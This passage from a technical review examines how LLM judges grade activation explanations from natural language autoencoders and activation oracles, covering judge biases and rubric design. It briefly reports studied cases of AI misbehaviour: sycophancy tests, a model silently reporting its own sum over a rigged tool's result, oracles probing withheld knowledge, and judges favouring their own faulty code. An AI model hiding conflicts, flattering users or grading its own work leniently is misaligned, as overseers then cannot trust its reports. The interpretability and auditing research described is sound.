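NLA explanations are long enough to contain both true and false statements, so graders usually split them into individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from each explanation. Haiku then judged how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it. For example, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about a theme, while a claim that the text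 mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong is about an entity. The most specific claims are about details such as an alleged quotation.

Zhang and Turner report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one explanation said that a passage about Korean historical records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

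Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read NLA explanations for their themes. This is sensible, but the difference between 64% and 24% is partly a result of what counts as a theme. A broad claim is more likely than a narrow one to be true of any given passage, even if the explanation contains little information from the activation.

Two other signs suggested that a claim was true. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several of a passage's last ten tokens were more often true than claims that did not. Deleting a true claim from an explanation also generally made it harder for the NLA's second model to rebuild the activation than deleting a false one did. This effect was noisy for individual passages, so it is only a weak check on any one claim.

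The Haiku judge is reportedly generally reliable, though it sometimes puts claims in the wrong category. The Korean example suggests how this can happen. "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. If the passage had mentioned the annals by their English name, the claim would have been right, but a judge that did not recognise the Korean title could easily have marked it false.

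The rules for claims that the text neither confirms nor rules out matter at least as much as such slips. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, of which the passage supports four, contradicts two and leaves four open. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* counts unsupported claims together with contradicted ones, so this explanation would be 60% unsupported or contradicted. By that measure, the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models score between 76% and 93%. Zhang and Turner told their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to skip claims whose truth it could not determine. If it skipped the four open claims, the same explanation would be 67% accurate. Their prompt also asked for lenient partial credit, yet their ordinary NLA scored only 7.6%, down from 21% before the final stage of training. Claim accuracy is therefore comparable between papers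 only if they use the same rules.

### Why judges go wrong, and what a stronger one would fix

Some of these errors come from misreading or missing knowledge. For example, a judge misses a contradiction in a long passage, puts a claim in the wrong category or fails to recognize a foreign title. A stronger model would make fewer such errors, which is a good reason not to use the cheapest judge for difficult material such as advanced mathematics.

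A stronger judge only partly solves the problem of plausible falsehoods. An explainer is a language model, so what it invents tends to be plausible, and a question makes invention easier by giving it material to build on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an oracle and asked it about a target model's answer to a request about electronic locks. The oracle made up a rationale about how memorable brand names are. They found such inventions harder to recognise than those of an NLA, which receives no question. A stronger judge can reject a claim that the passage contradicts. But if the claim is about why the target model did something, the passage often fits several reasons, and the judge can only choose the one that seems most likely.

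Vagueness is a different problem, because a vague claim can pass even an accurate truth check. Bazzani and Mossing give an example in which two NLAs explain a notice about a Korean language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, which the text does not support. The other NLA, which a judge had penalised for false claims throughout training, described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" in a "likely university setting". This description is true but would also fit thousands of other notices.

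Even a more capable judge would accept vague but true explanations if it were told only to check truth. Asking it to check specificity too could help, but a judge that sees a single explanation has to come up with the other activations that explanation might fit. Comparing explanations makes this easier. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* pairs similar passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asks a judge who lent the book. The score is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer when it reads the passage's own explanation, minus the probability it assigns to that answer when it reads the other passage's explanation. An explanation that says only that someone lent a book scores zero, even though it is true.

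A stronger judge could make text inversion worse. When the judge has the passage as a reference, the better it recognises paraphrases, the more reliably it will reward the explainer for reading nothing but the text. The remedy is to run a text-only baseline and to run the oracle itself without activations.

The second check, a run without activations, matters because an oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what a Chinese model was withholding about subjects such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle began as a copy of that model, so it had learned the same facts, and on some prompts it revealed more without activations than with them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an explainer that had knowledge the target model lacked also tended to fill in answers from that knowledge. In the conference version of their study, Jakkli and colleagues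 recommend both tasks that rule out text inversion and a run without activations as standard checks.

A better judge would still have no ground truth about what the target model represents. Graders therefore often leave claims about it unscored, which is honest but leaves out the claims people most want to check. Bazzani and Mossing used a rubric in which claims about the model's inner state neither add to nor subtract from the score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* leaves claims about hidden computation ungraded, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their accuracy results to claims about the text.

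A judge that relies on the text could reject a useful explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. A judge using the prompt as its reference would have called those mentions unsupported. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, which fitted the explanations well. People often examine activations because a model has behaved unusually, and in such cases the correct explanation may well look implausible.

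Checking an explanation against other evidence about the model can help more than getting a second opinion on the text. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations referred to deception, which a judge could have read as a plan to deceive. But the references appeared only at the misreported answer, not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy. They then traced which SAE features had influenced the output and found that the model had worked out its own answer before it called the tool. This supported their account of where 491 came from but did not directly settle whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

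### Failures that come from the measurement

Bauer and colleagues reply that some of the poor results for oracles come from how researchers tested them, including giving them too few activations. They asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and graded its answers for correctness out of five. The oracle averaged 1.26 when given only the final token's activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. At about 20 tokens, it matched a text-only baseline in which Qwen3-8B answered the same question from the full text. The oracle also hallucinated less as they supplied more activations.

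This is a fair criticism of the backtracking result in the earlier study, where the oracle saw only a handful of tokens around the change of course. The 10% of answers that were correct and specific probably understates what it could have done with more tokens. Even 2.10 out of five is a low score, though, and a longer stretch of activations also gives an oracle more text to recover. The comparison with the full-text baseline partly addresses the concern about text recovery, since the oracle beat that baseline at 50 tokens. But these scores are for free-text answers, so they depend on the same kind of judgment that makes the other results uncertain.

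They also point out that oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, so counting correct answers can make a useful oracle look worthless. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. Yet it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, and its AUC, which measures this ranking without a fixed threshold, was 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

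It is not clear that the near-chance sycophancy result in the earlier study was largely an artefact of this kind, as Bauer and colleagues conclude, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC of 0.60 for sycophancy. The two studies used different tests, and the earlier one used only ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference and ten without. Twenty prompts are too few to distinguish 0.60 from either chance or 0.83, so the two results may not conflict.

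The threshold argument applies less well to the test with identical fragments, although a fixed cut-off could still have hidden a small shift in the oracle's confidence between complete and incomplete problems. The oracle reported missing information for more than half of the fragments, so it was not answering "No" by default. Its answer varied between fragments but almost never changed when the same fragment came from a different problem, as one would expect if it was responding mainly to the words.

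## Known biases of LLM graders and their effect on explanation grades

LLM judges make some of the same errors on explanations as on any other text. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in LLM judges of chatbot answers: towards answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers the judge itself had written. Researchers have since documented many more biases, mostly on chat answers, medical advice and code, so their effects on explanations are largely inferred. Bauer and colleagues provide some direct evidence on explanations, reporting both noise and sensitivity to prompt wording in the grading of oracle answers. A 2023 test on automated neuron labels showed that text inside an explanation can also sway the model that grades it.

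### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two texts may choose one because of where it appears. Evaluators measure this by showing each pair in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes, and position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on chatbot answers and found position biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. For a judge that never declares a tie, a bias of 0.192 means a flip rate of at least 38%.

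Newer judges tend to show less position bias, but its size depends on the task. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that LLM judges from 2026 hardly change their verdicts when the answers swap places. Yet MiniMax-M2.7, also from 2026, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a deliberately difficult set of answers in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test, but a very strong one on the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). It judged 908 pairs of summaries inconsistently, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one.

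The usual remedy for position bias is to run both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. This doubles the number of calls and leaves some pairs undecided. Grading one explanation at a time avoids the bias between explanations, although the order of the score options in the rubric may also affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests rotating the options so that each appears equally often in every position, which takes ten calls per item on a five-point scale.

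For explanations, the main risk is in comparing two explainers directly. An evaluator who always showed the new explainer's text second to a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 could report an improvement that doesn't exist. This is an inference from other tasks, but order probably matters most when the choice is close, and two explanations of one activation are often both plausible.

### Length

Recent measurements of length bias disagree. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict, for every judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, even after controlling for which model wrote it. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless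 filler to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for their weakest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

The filler test is the most convincing of these because filler adds nothing useful, whereas a longer medical answer may contain more useful advice. The near-zero correlations come from a single prompt, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from them. The results suggest that stronger judges have less of this bias but still have some.

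Evaluators can compare texts of similar length or statistically adjust scores for length. But an explanation may be longer because it contains more information, and the adjustment removes credit for that too.

An explanation's length may bias its grade in either direction, although both effects are inferred. An NLA writes several paragraphs where an oracle may answer with a single word, such as "tree". A judge that rates overall quality would probably favour the paragraphs even if the single word were correct, and an explainer trained on such ratings could learn to write more. Claim-by-claim grading can have the opposite effect, because each extra sentence may contain an error.

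### The judge's own style and model family

Judges may rate their own answers highly because the answers are good. Ansari and colleagues allowed for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

The study measures how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average, so an answer that its own model ranks third and the others rank fifth scores +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by 2.94. The judges saw the answers without model names, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. Removing the rubric made almost no difference (1.26 places). A review by physicians is unfinished, so the study can't show whose ranking was more medically accurate.

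In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested LLM judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. Judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed output if it was their own. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly but was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. A model that writes faulty code because it misunderstands a problem may misunderstand the problem again as a judge, so this bias may not be favouritism.

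A judge from another model family is the standard remedy, though it may be more expensive or less capable on the material. The family matters as well as the exact model, since *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families. (Llama and Mistral judges did not.)

Self-preference matters most for explanations when one model both writes and grades them, because a false claim that seemed plausible to the model when writing will probably seem plausible to it when grading. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges prefer text that is more predictable to them, so style could also distort comparisons between methods. For example, a Claude judge might score a fluent paragraph by another Claude model above a terse but correct label from an oracle built on Qwen. None of these studies measured self-preference on explanations. Self-preference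 should affect detection scores less, because a program computes them by comparing the judge's predictions with recorded activations.

### Leniency and scores near the top of the scale

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how lenient it is, so evaluators need to measure separately how many good items it accepts and how many bad ones it rejects. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026), which studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, also found that leniency was common. Accepting an incomplete task was the most common error for every judge and made up two-thirds of all the judges' errors.

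A lenient judge makes large differences in quality look small. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good explanations and 75% of bad ones. An explainer whose explanations are good half the time would get a pass rate of about 86%, and one whose explanations are good a fifth of the time would get about 79%.

One remedy is a minority veto, which rejects an item if even a few judges object. It worked better than a majority vote in *Beyond Consensus*, but it requires several judges and can't catch an error they all miss. A statistical correction based on a small set of human labels did better still, with a maximum error of 1.2% in the estimated share of valid feedback, though people have to spend time labelling.

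A lenient judge would probably accept vague explanations too, since they resemble incomplete tasks. This is an inference, and judges are not always lenient. The judges that checked NLA claims against the source text rejected most of them.

Numerical ratings have a similar weakness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judges separately rate both responses in pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. On a ten-point scale, the preferred responses nearly always scored highly, often above 8, but two of the stronger judges also gave the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8.

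LLM judges often give two responses the same score. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1% and increased the share of pairs ranked correctly, but it also raised the share ranked in the wrong order from 7.4% to 11.7%.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score:

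score = Σ i × p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability that the judge's next token is the number i. If a judge puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, the score is 8.4 instead of 8. This produces finer distinctions without extra calls, but it requires access to token probabilities. Norman and colleagues note that most providers in their study do not expose them. Ranking the items against one another also breaks ties, but it brings back order effects.

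If explanation grades also bunch near the top of the scale, a real improvement in an explainer may hardly change its average score. They don't always bunch there, though. In Bauer and colleagues' study, grades for the oracle's answers about backtracking averaged below the middle of the scale.

### Repeated runs and prompt wording

The same judge can give the same text different grades on different runs. Girrbach and colleagues had judges rate each response ten times with moderate randomness in their output. The most consistent judges gave their most common score in 70 to 80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40 to 50%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated pairwise comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks with two small OpenAI models, and 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. The study also randomised the order of the answers, so some of that variation may be position bias.

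Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off random sampling, reduces the variation at no extra cost but does not eliminate it. Taking the majority verdict over several runs also helps, but in Yagubyan's data it took 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, which makes grading 11 times as expensive. Neither remedy corrects a consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the worst position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, was also among the most repeatable.

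As with feature scores, this variation matters more for individual explanations than for averages, so someone deciding whether one alarming NLA explanation is credible should repeat the grading.

Evaluators can measure a judge's sensitivity to wording by rewriting the prompt without changing its meaning. In Yagubyan's test, which covered only ten questions, an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) began with 37 models and five kinds of judge prompt and found that the best prompt depends heavily on the model. A prompt copied from another paper may therefore work badly with a different judge.

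The remedy is to grade a sample with several wordings and report the spread, which requires a separate grading run for each wording. Choosing the best wording also requires labelled examples. A clearer rubric can help, but judges do not always follow one. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge told to grade only specificity might therefore also reward good prose.

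### Grading without a reference

When the prompt contains no correct answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Grading the same items with and without a reference would measure the effect directly, but the available evidence is less direct. Norman and colleagues compared judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct verdicts on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The judges' Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. On chatbot answers labelled by preference, all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. The choice of judge therefore matters much more when the judge has to determine what is correct.

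A judge can misgrade an explanation when the target model is wrong. Suppose a model miscalculates 17 × 23 as 381, and an explanation correctly describes the activation as representing 381. A judge that has the correct answer, 391, might mark the explanation as false. A judge can also err when the target model has information that the judge lacks, as may have happened with the Korean chronicle in the NLA study.

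Giving the judge the source passage or a known answer reduces these errors. But someone has to produce the answer, and a judge that has only the passage may reward an explainer for repeating it.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this last problem is serious. The study used 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. For each excerpt, five models each wrote a sentence about what the speaker was trying to express, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all 3,560 sentences. People rated only 60 of them, 12 from each model, with three raters per sentence.

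The judge's ranking of the five models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Both rankings had the same two models at the bottom. One of these was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose sentences often broke off in the middle, so part of the agreement may reflect a fault that was easy to notice. The judge was not much help in distinguishing the better models, since it ranked GPT-5.1 third and the human raters ranked it first.

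In one of the largest disagreements over a single sentence, a speaker had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the astonishment was not explicitly stated. Another excerpt was little more than "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay." A model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The human raters gave this 2.22 and the judge gave it 5. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge penalised reasonable inference and rewarded surface similarity.

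The study's cases were chosen because the disagreement was large, so they don't show how common the problem is. The judge is also an older model. But an explanation of an activation is useful mainly when it goes beyond the words of the passage, and a judge with this tendency would favour explainers that rely on text inversion. This effect is inferred, since the study did not involve activations.

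### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges might seem to solve most of these problems, but it only removes errors that differ between judges. If one judge scores an explanation a point too high and another a point too low, the average is right. If both score it a point too high, so does the average. When all judges have errors of the same typical size and every pair has the same correlation ρ, a panel of k judges reduces the error variance to this fraction of a single judge's:

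ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. Dividing 1 by this fraction gives the number of independent judges that would be as accurate as the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

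The panel of judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge requires labelled data, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice without labels. Running one judge several times is a poor substitute for a panel. Yang and colleagues found that errors across repeated runs were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97, and that taking five votes from their weakest judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

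Panels are most useful against biases that vary between judges. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference, but didn't eliminate it, by using a panel of judges from five model families. Self-preference is partly independent across judges, because only one or two panel members are likely to favour any particular explainer. Panels reduce leniency much less, since every model family in *OSReward* was lenient.

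For explanations of activations, the error that judges share is probably large. Every judge on the panel gets the same explanation and none has access to what the activation represents, so a false but plausible account of the target model's reasoning could get high grades from all of them. Even on Kohli's simpler task, the panel was wrong on about 9% of the items where all nine judges agreed.

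## Writing a rubric for explanations

A rubric determines which faults lower an explanation's grade. Most published rubrics for explanations of activations target one or two faults, so an explanation with a different fault can still score well. Someone writing a new rubric has to choose what the judge sees, whether it gives one score or several, and whether it grades whole explanations or single claims. They also have to decide what scale to use, whether the judge compares explanations with each other, and how to score claims that nobody can check.

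### What to show the judge

A judge given only the explanation can rate how vague it sounds but can't tell whether it is true. A judge that also has the passage can check claims about the text. To check claims about what the target model was planning to write, it also needs the text that came next. Bazzani and Mossing gave their factuality judge the text up to the activation and four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens each. Using several continuations is fairer than using one, since a model can assign a high probability to a word and still sample a different one.

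Extra material can also mislead the judge. If it has the correct answer, it may mark down an explanation that accurately describes the target model's mistake. In a test on mathematics problems, Bazzani and Mossing gave the judge both the correct answer and Qwen3-8B's answer, which should reduce this risk.

A rubric's wording may sway the judge's verdict regardless of what the explanation says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, in rubrics for medical answers, the text of a criterion correlated with the judge's verdicts even when the analysis left out the answers. Some of this correlation is expected, since most answers will fail a demanding criterion. A simple check is to replace each explanation with one written for a different activation and grade it with the same rubric. If the mismatched explanations pass a criterion as often as the matching ones, that criterion isn't measuring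 anything about the activation.

### One score or several, for the text or for each claim

An overall score mixes qualities that an evaluator may want to measure separately. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with LLM judges, uses separate criteria by default and grades each one in its own call so that the judge doesn't confuse them. A judge grading explanations is likely to confuse specificity with truth, because a detailed explanation looks well informed. Separate calls cost more, since grading 1,000 explanations on three criteria takes 3,000 calls.

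Naming a criterion in a rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge applies it. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined two judges that rated summaries on four criteria, including fluency. The judges' fluency scores conflicted with the experts' ratings. Yet a simple predictor trained on a few dozen SAE features of the judges' activations agreed with the experts on fluency, so the activations contained information about fluency that the scores did not reflect. An evaluator should therefore check each criterion separately and not assume that a longer rubric is more informative.

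Bazzani and Mossing graded whole explanations in training but split them into claims for evaluation. Scoring the whole text takes less compute, but the judge has to weigh errors against true statements, such as one invented name against three true remarks about the topic, and a rubric can't easily specify how. Splitting makes the weighing explicit but requires rules for counting claims. For example, if an explanation makes the same true remark in three paragraphs and also invents a name, it is 75% accurate when every mention counts but 50% accurate when each distinct claim counts once.

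Splitting an explanation too finely causes a different error. "Bob lent Alice a book" is false if Alice was the lender, but a judge could split it into three true claims: someone lent a book, Alice was involved, and Bob was involved.

### Scales, comparisons and claims nobody can check

Yes-or-no questions suit faults with a fairly clear boundary. When Bazzani and Mossing injected a concept into the target model's activations, they asked the judge whether the NLA's explanation was noticeably about that concept and, separately, whether the text was gibberish. For the first question, a single incidental use of a common word in an unrelated sense did not count as a yes.

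Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge's verdicts with reference labels on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with graded scales. On those four, it was within one step of the label 85% to 93% of the time. This doesn't show that yes-or-no questions are better in general, because the test had only one such criterion and exact matches are easier with two options. It does suggest that a one-point difference on a scale means little for a single item.

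Specificity comes in degrees, so it probably needs a scale, with a description of what earns each score. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. The paper trains a language model to describe SAE features from their directions alone, without example passages. To select reliable descriptions for training, it uses a judge to rate existing ones for specificity from 1 to 5. A 5 is a precise and nearly complete account, and a 2 is "a vague umbrella label". The prompt also caps phrases such as "sentence endings" at 2, unless the active tokens share a more concrete role that the description names. Listing bad phrases probably helps more than the word "vague" alone, because it gives the judge something to compare with.

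An evaluator can also give a scale meaning by testing it on cases where the answer should be no. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the judge scored from 0 to 10 whether an explanation indicated that Qwen3-8B had made up a fact, and they counted the explanations that scored 7 or more. On transcripts without fabrication, only about 1% of explanations scored that high.

Comparing explanations side by side introduces order effects, but it shows the judge how specific an explanation could have been. Bazzani and Mossing's factuality judge receives eight explanations of the same activation, shuffled and labelled with letters, and scores each one. However, a mediocre explanation may score higher in a weak group. This matters little when the scores only rank explanations within a group, as in their training. Grading one explanation at a time is safer when people will compare the scores across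 studies.

The remaining choice is how to score claims the judge cannot check. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the evaluator decides whether to skip these verdicts, give them partial credit, score them as zero or count them as failures. In the earlier example of an explanation with four supported claims, two contradicted and four open, skipping the open claims gives 67% accuracy, half credit gives 60% and no credit gives 40%.

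If the evaluator skips claims that nobody can check, an explanation with one true claim and nine uncheckable ones scores 100%. If the evaluator gives uncheckable claims no credit, the explainer loses credit for describing the target model's plans and suspicions. It is better to skip these claims and report the share skipped next to the accuracy score.

### Five published rubrics compared

Bauer and colleagues wrote five questions for grading activation oracles' answers, originally as a training reward. The questions are whether the answer passes a "swap test", is specific and falsifiable, adds meaningful insight, is "not clearly, obviously wrong" and follows instructions. In the swap test, the oracle receives activations from a meaningfully different context, and its answer should change. This catches stock phrases such as "uncertain about its calculations", which an oracle could give in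 either context.

Plausible inventions can pass all five questions, because a specific guess is seldom obviously wrong. Text inversion can pass too, because a different context usually contains different words, and an oracle that only recovers nearby text will change its answer with them. Keeping the tokens identical makes the test stricter, but the oracle can still recover words from just before them, as it apparently did with "units digit" in the 17 × 23 example.

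Bazzani and Mossing's factuality rubric has the judge score overall accuracy from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raise the score substantially, false claims lower it sharply, and vague truths, such as "this is a text about a topic", barely raise it. Claims that nobody can check don't affect the score, and a short explanation without errors scores higher than a more detailed one with some errors. The rubric catches invented details and, at least in theory, vague truths. It doesn't catch copying, because an exact quotation from the passage is both specific and correct.

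The anchors also don't match the rules well. The anchor for 1 is "mostly invented, wrong, or uncheckable", so an explanation that is mainly about the target model's inner state gets the same score as one that is mainly false. No anchor covers an explanation that is true but vague throughout. The rules suggest a score near 1, but a judge that relied on the anchors could give it a 5 ("mostly correct"). These problems matter more when the scores are used to train the explainer, as they were here.

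Their latent-knowledge prompt is narrower. It tests whether explanations reveal the age group or native language of a document's author, or the period in which the author wrote. The judge reads explanations of four to eight activations from the document, but not the document itself. It lists each distinct claim about the author, under the instruction "Do NOT reconcile, intersect, or merge different claims". A program then combines the claims and gives partial credit when they point to different answers.

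If one explanation implies a teenage author and another implies an author over 30, a judge without the instruction might pick whichever fits its own reading of the other clues, and the NLA would get full credit despite contradicting itself. The prompt catches this contradiction but not errors unrelated to the author, so an explanation could invent most of a novel's plot and still get full marks for the period. The prompt can also be too harsh, because explicit claims override implied ones when they conflict, and one wrong explicit claim can cancel several correct hints.

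Meng and colleagues graded their feature descriptions by whether they matched existing ones from Neuronpedia, a public collection. The judge answers yes if the two concepts are synonymous or overlap strongly, if one is broader than the other, or if they have "a strong direct logical/contextual association". It answers no only if they are "meaningfully unrelated". This test catches descriptions of the wrong subject, and it does reject many. Before training, their best model matched the reference for at most 2.5% of features, compared with 52% to 81% afterwards.

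However, it lets vague explanations pass. If the reference is "cricket", "sports" passes as a broader concept, and "grass" might pass by association. Meng and colleagues were much stricter about vagueness when they filtered the reference descriptions than when they graded their own model's output.

Some leniency is reasonable because the references are often poor. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 features by hand and found that only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate description. One reference that survived the filtering was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", for a feature whose strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever". Their model's description was "forever", and a judge requiring a strict match might have marked this better description as wrong. This is a reason to accept descriptions narrower than the reference, but not broader ones.

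The original activation oracle work used a five-point scale from Minder and colleagues. The task was to identify what kind of data a model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice. An auditing agent read ten of the oracle's answers and wrote a hypothesis, which an LLM judge graded. Although 2 out of 5 looks low on its own, Anthropic describes it as a good score because it means the auditor identified the subject of the fine-tuning. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model or its training. There was little to notice, because half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, which largely prevented broader misbehaviour.

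This scale penalizes hypotheses about the wrong subject but accepts rough ones, since "medicine" is enough for a 2. A guess that the model is misaligned, with no subject named, would get a 3, although five of the six models showed almost no general misalignment. Because the judge grades the agent's hypothesis, the score doesn't separate the oracle's contribution from the agent's reasoning.

### Four answers to one question

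The following invented example resembles a case in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, in which the oracle received activations only for "-4006." Suppose a model is working out 48 × 17 + 365 − 94. It writes "48 × 17 = 816. 816 + 365 = 1181. 1181 − 94 = 1087. So the answer is 1087." It then continues "Wait, is 48 × 17 really 816?" An evaluator gives an oracle the activations from the last "1087." and asks what the model is uncertain about. Here are four possible answers:

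- **A (specific and true):** "whether 48 × 17 is 816"
- **B (specific and false):** "whether to add 94 instead of subtracting it"
- **C (vague and true):** "the accuracy of its calculations"
- **D (copied from nearby text):** "whether the answer is 1087"

A single-score rubric asks how well the answer describes the model's uncertainty, from 1 to 9. A split rubric asks three questions:

- Is the answer true? (0 or 1)
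- How specific is it? (0 if it fits most arithmetic problems, 1 if it fits this problem but no particular step, 2 if it picks out one step)
- Does it go beyond what a reader of the text would probably say? (0 or 1)

The scores below are made up, but a reasonable judge could give them.

| Answer | Single score | True | Specific | Beyond the text | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
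| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The single score ranks the answers A, D, C, B. The copied answer, D, comes second because a model that is uncertain about the product is also uncertain about the total, and because the number makes the answer look precise. An oracle that always repeated the last number it could recover might average 7 out of 9 on questions like this one.

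Adding up the split scores gives A, B, D, C, which is arguably worse, because B is false and now ranks second on the strength of its detail. Multiplying the scores prevents this, but only A then gets any credit, and B, C and D look equally bad even though they have different faults and would need different remedies. Reporting the three columns separately is more useful. An evaluator who needs one number can report the share of answers that, like A, do well on all three.

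The SAEVerbalizer match test would be the loosest here. With A as the reference, C would pass because it is a broader concept, and D would pass because it is associated with A. B might also pass, since it concerns the same calculation.

A's mark for going beyond the text is the least certain entry in the table. The model took three steps, so someone who read only the text could correctly guess which one it would recheck about a third of the time, and perhaps more often if models tend to recheck multiplication. One answer like A is therefore weak evidence that the oracle read the activation.

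### A draft rubric

The draft rubric below is for NLA explanations and oracle answers about a passage. The judge receives the passage up to the activation, several continuations, the explanation and any question asked, but not the explainer's name. For line 5, it also receives about five answers from a text-only baseline.

| Instruction to the judge | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. List each distinct claim once. Keep together words that only make sense together. Do not reconcile claims that conflict. | Repetition inflates accuracy, fine splitting loses who did what, and a helpful judge hides contradictions. |
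| 2. Mark each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell". Being plausible does not make a claim supported, and being surprising does not make it contradicted. | Judges accept plausible inventions and may reject odd but useful explanations, such as the early mentions of Russian. |
| 3. Where the target model made a mistake, judge the claim by what the model did, not by the right answer. | A judge that knows the right answer may reject an accurate account of an error. |
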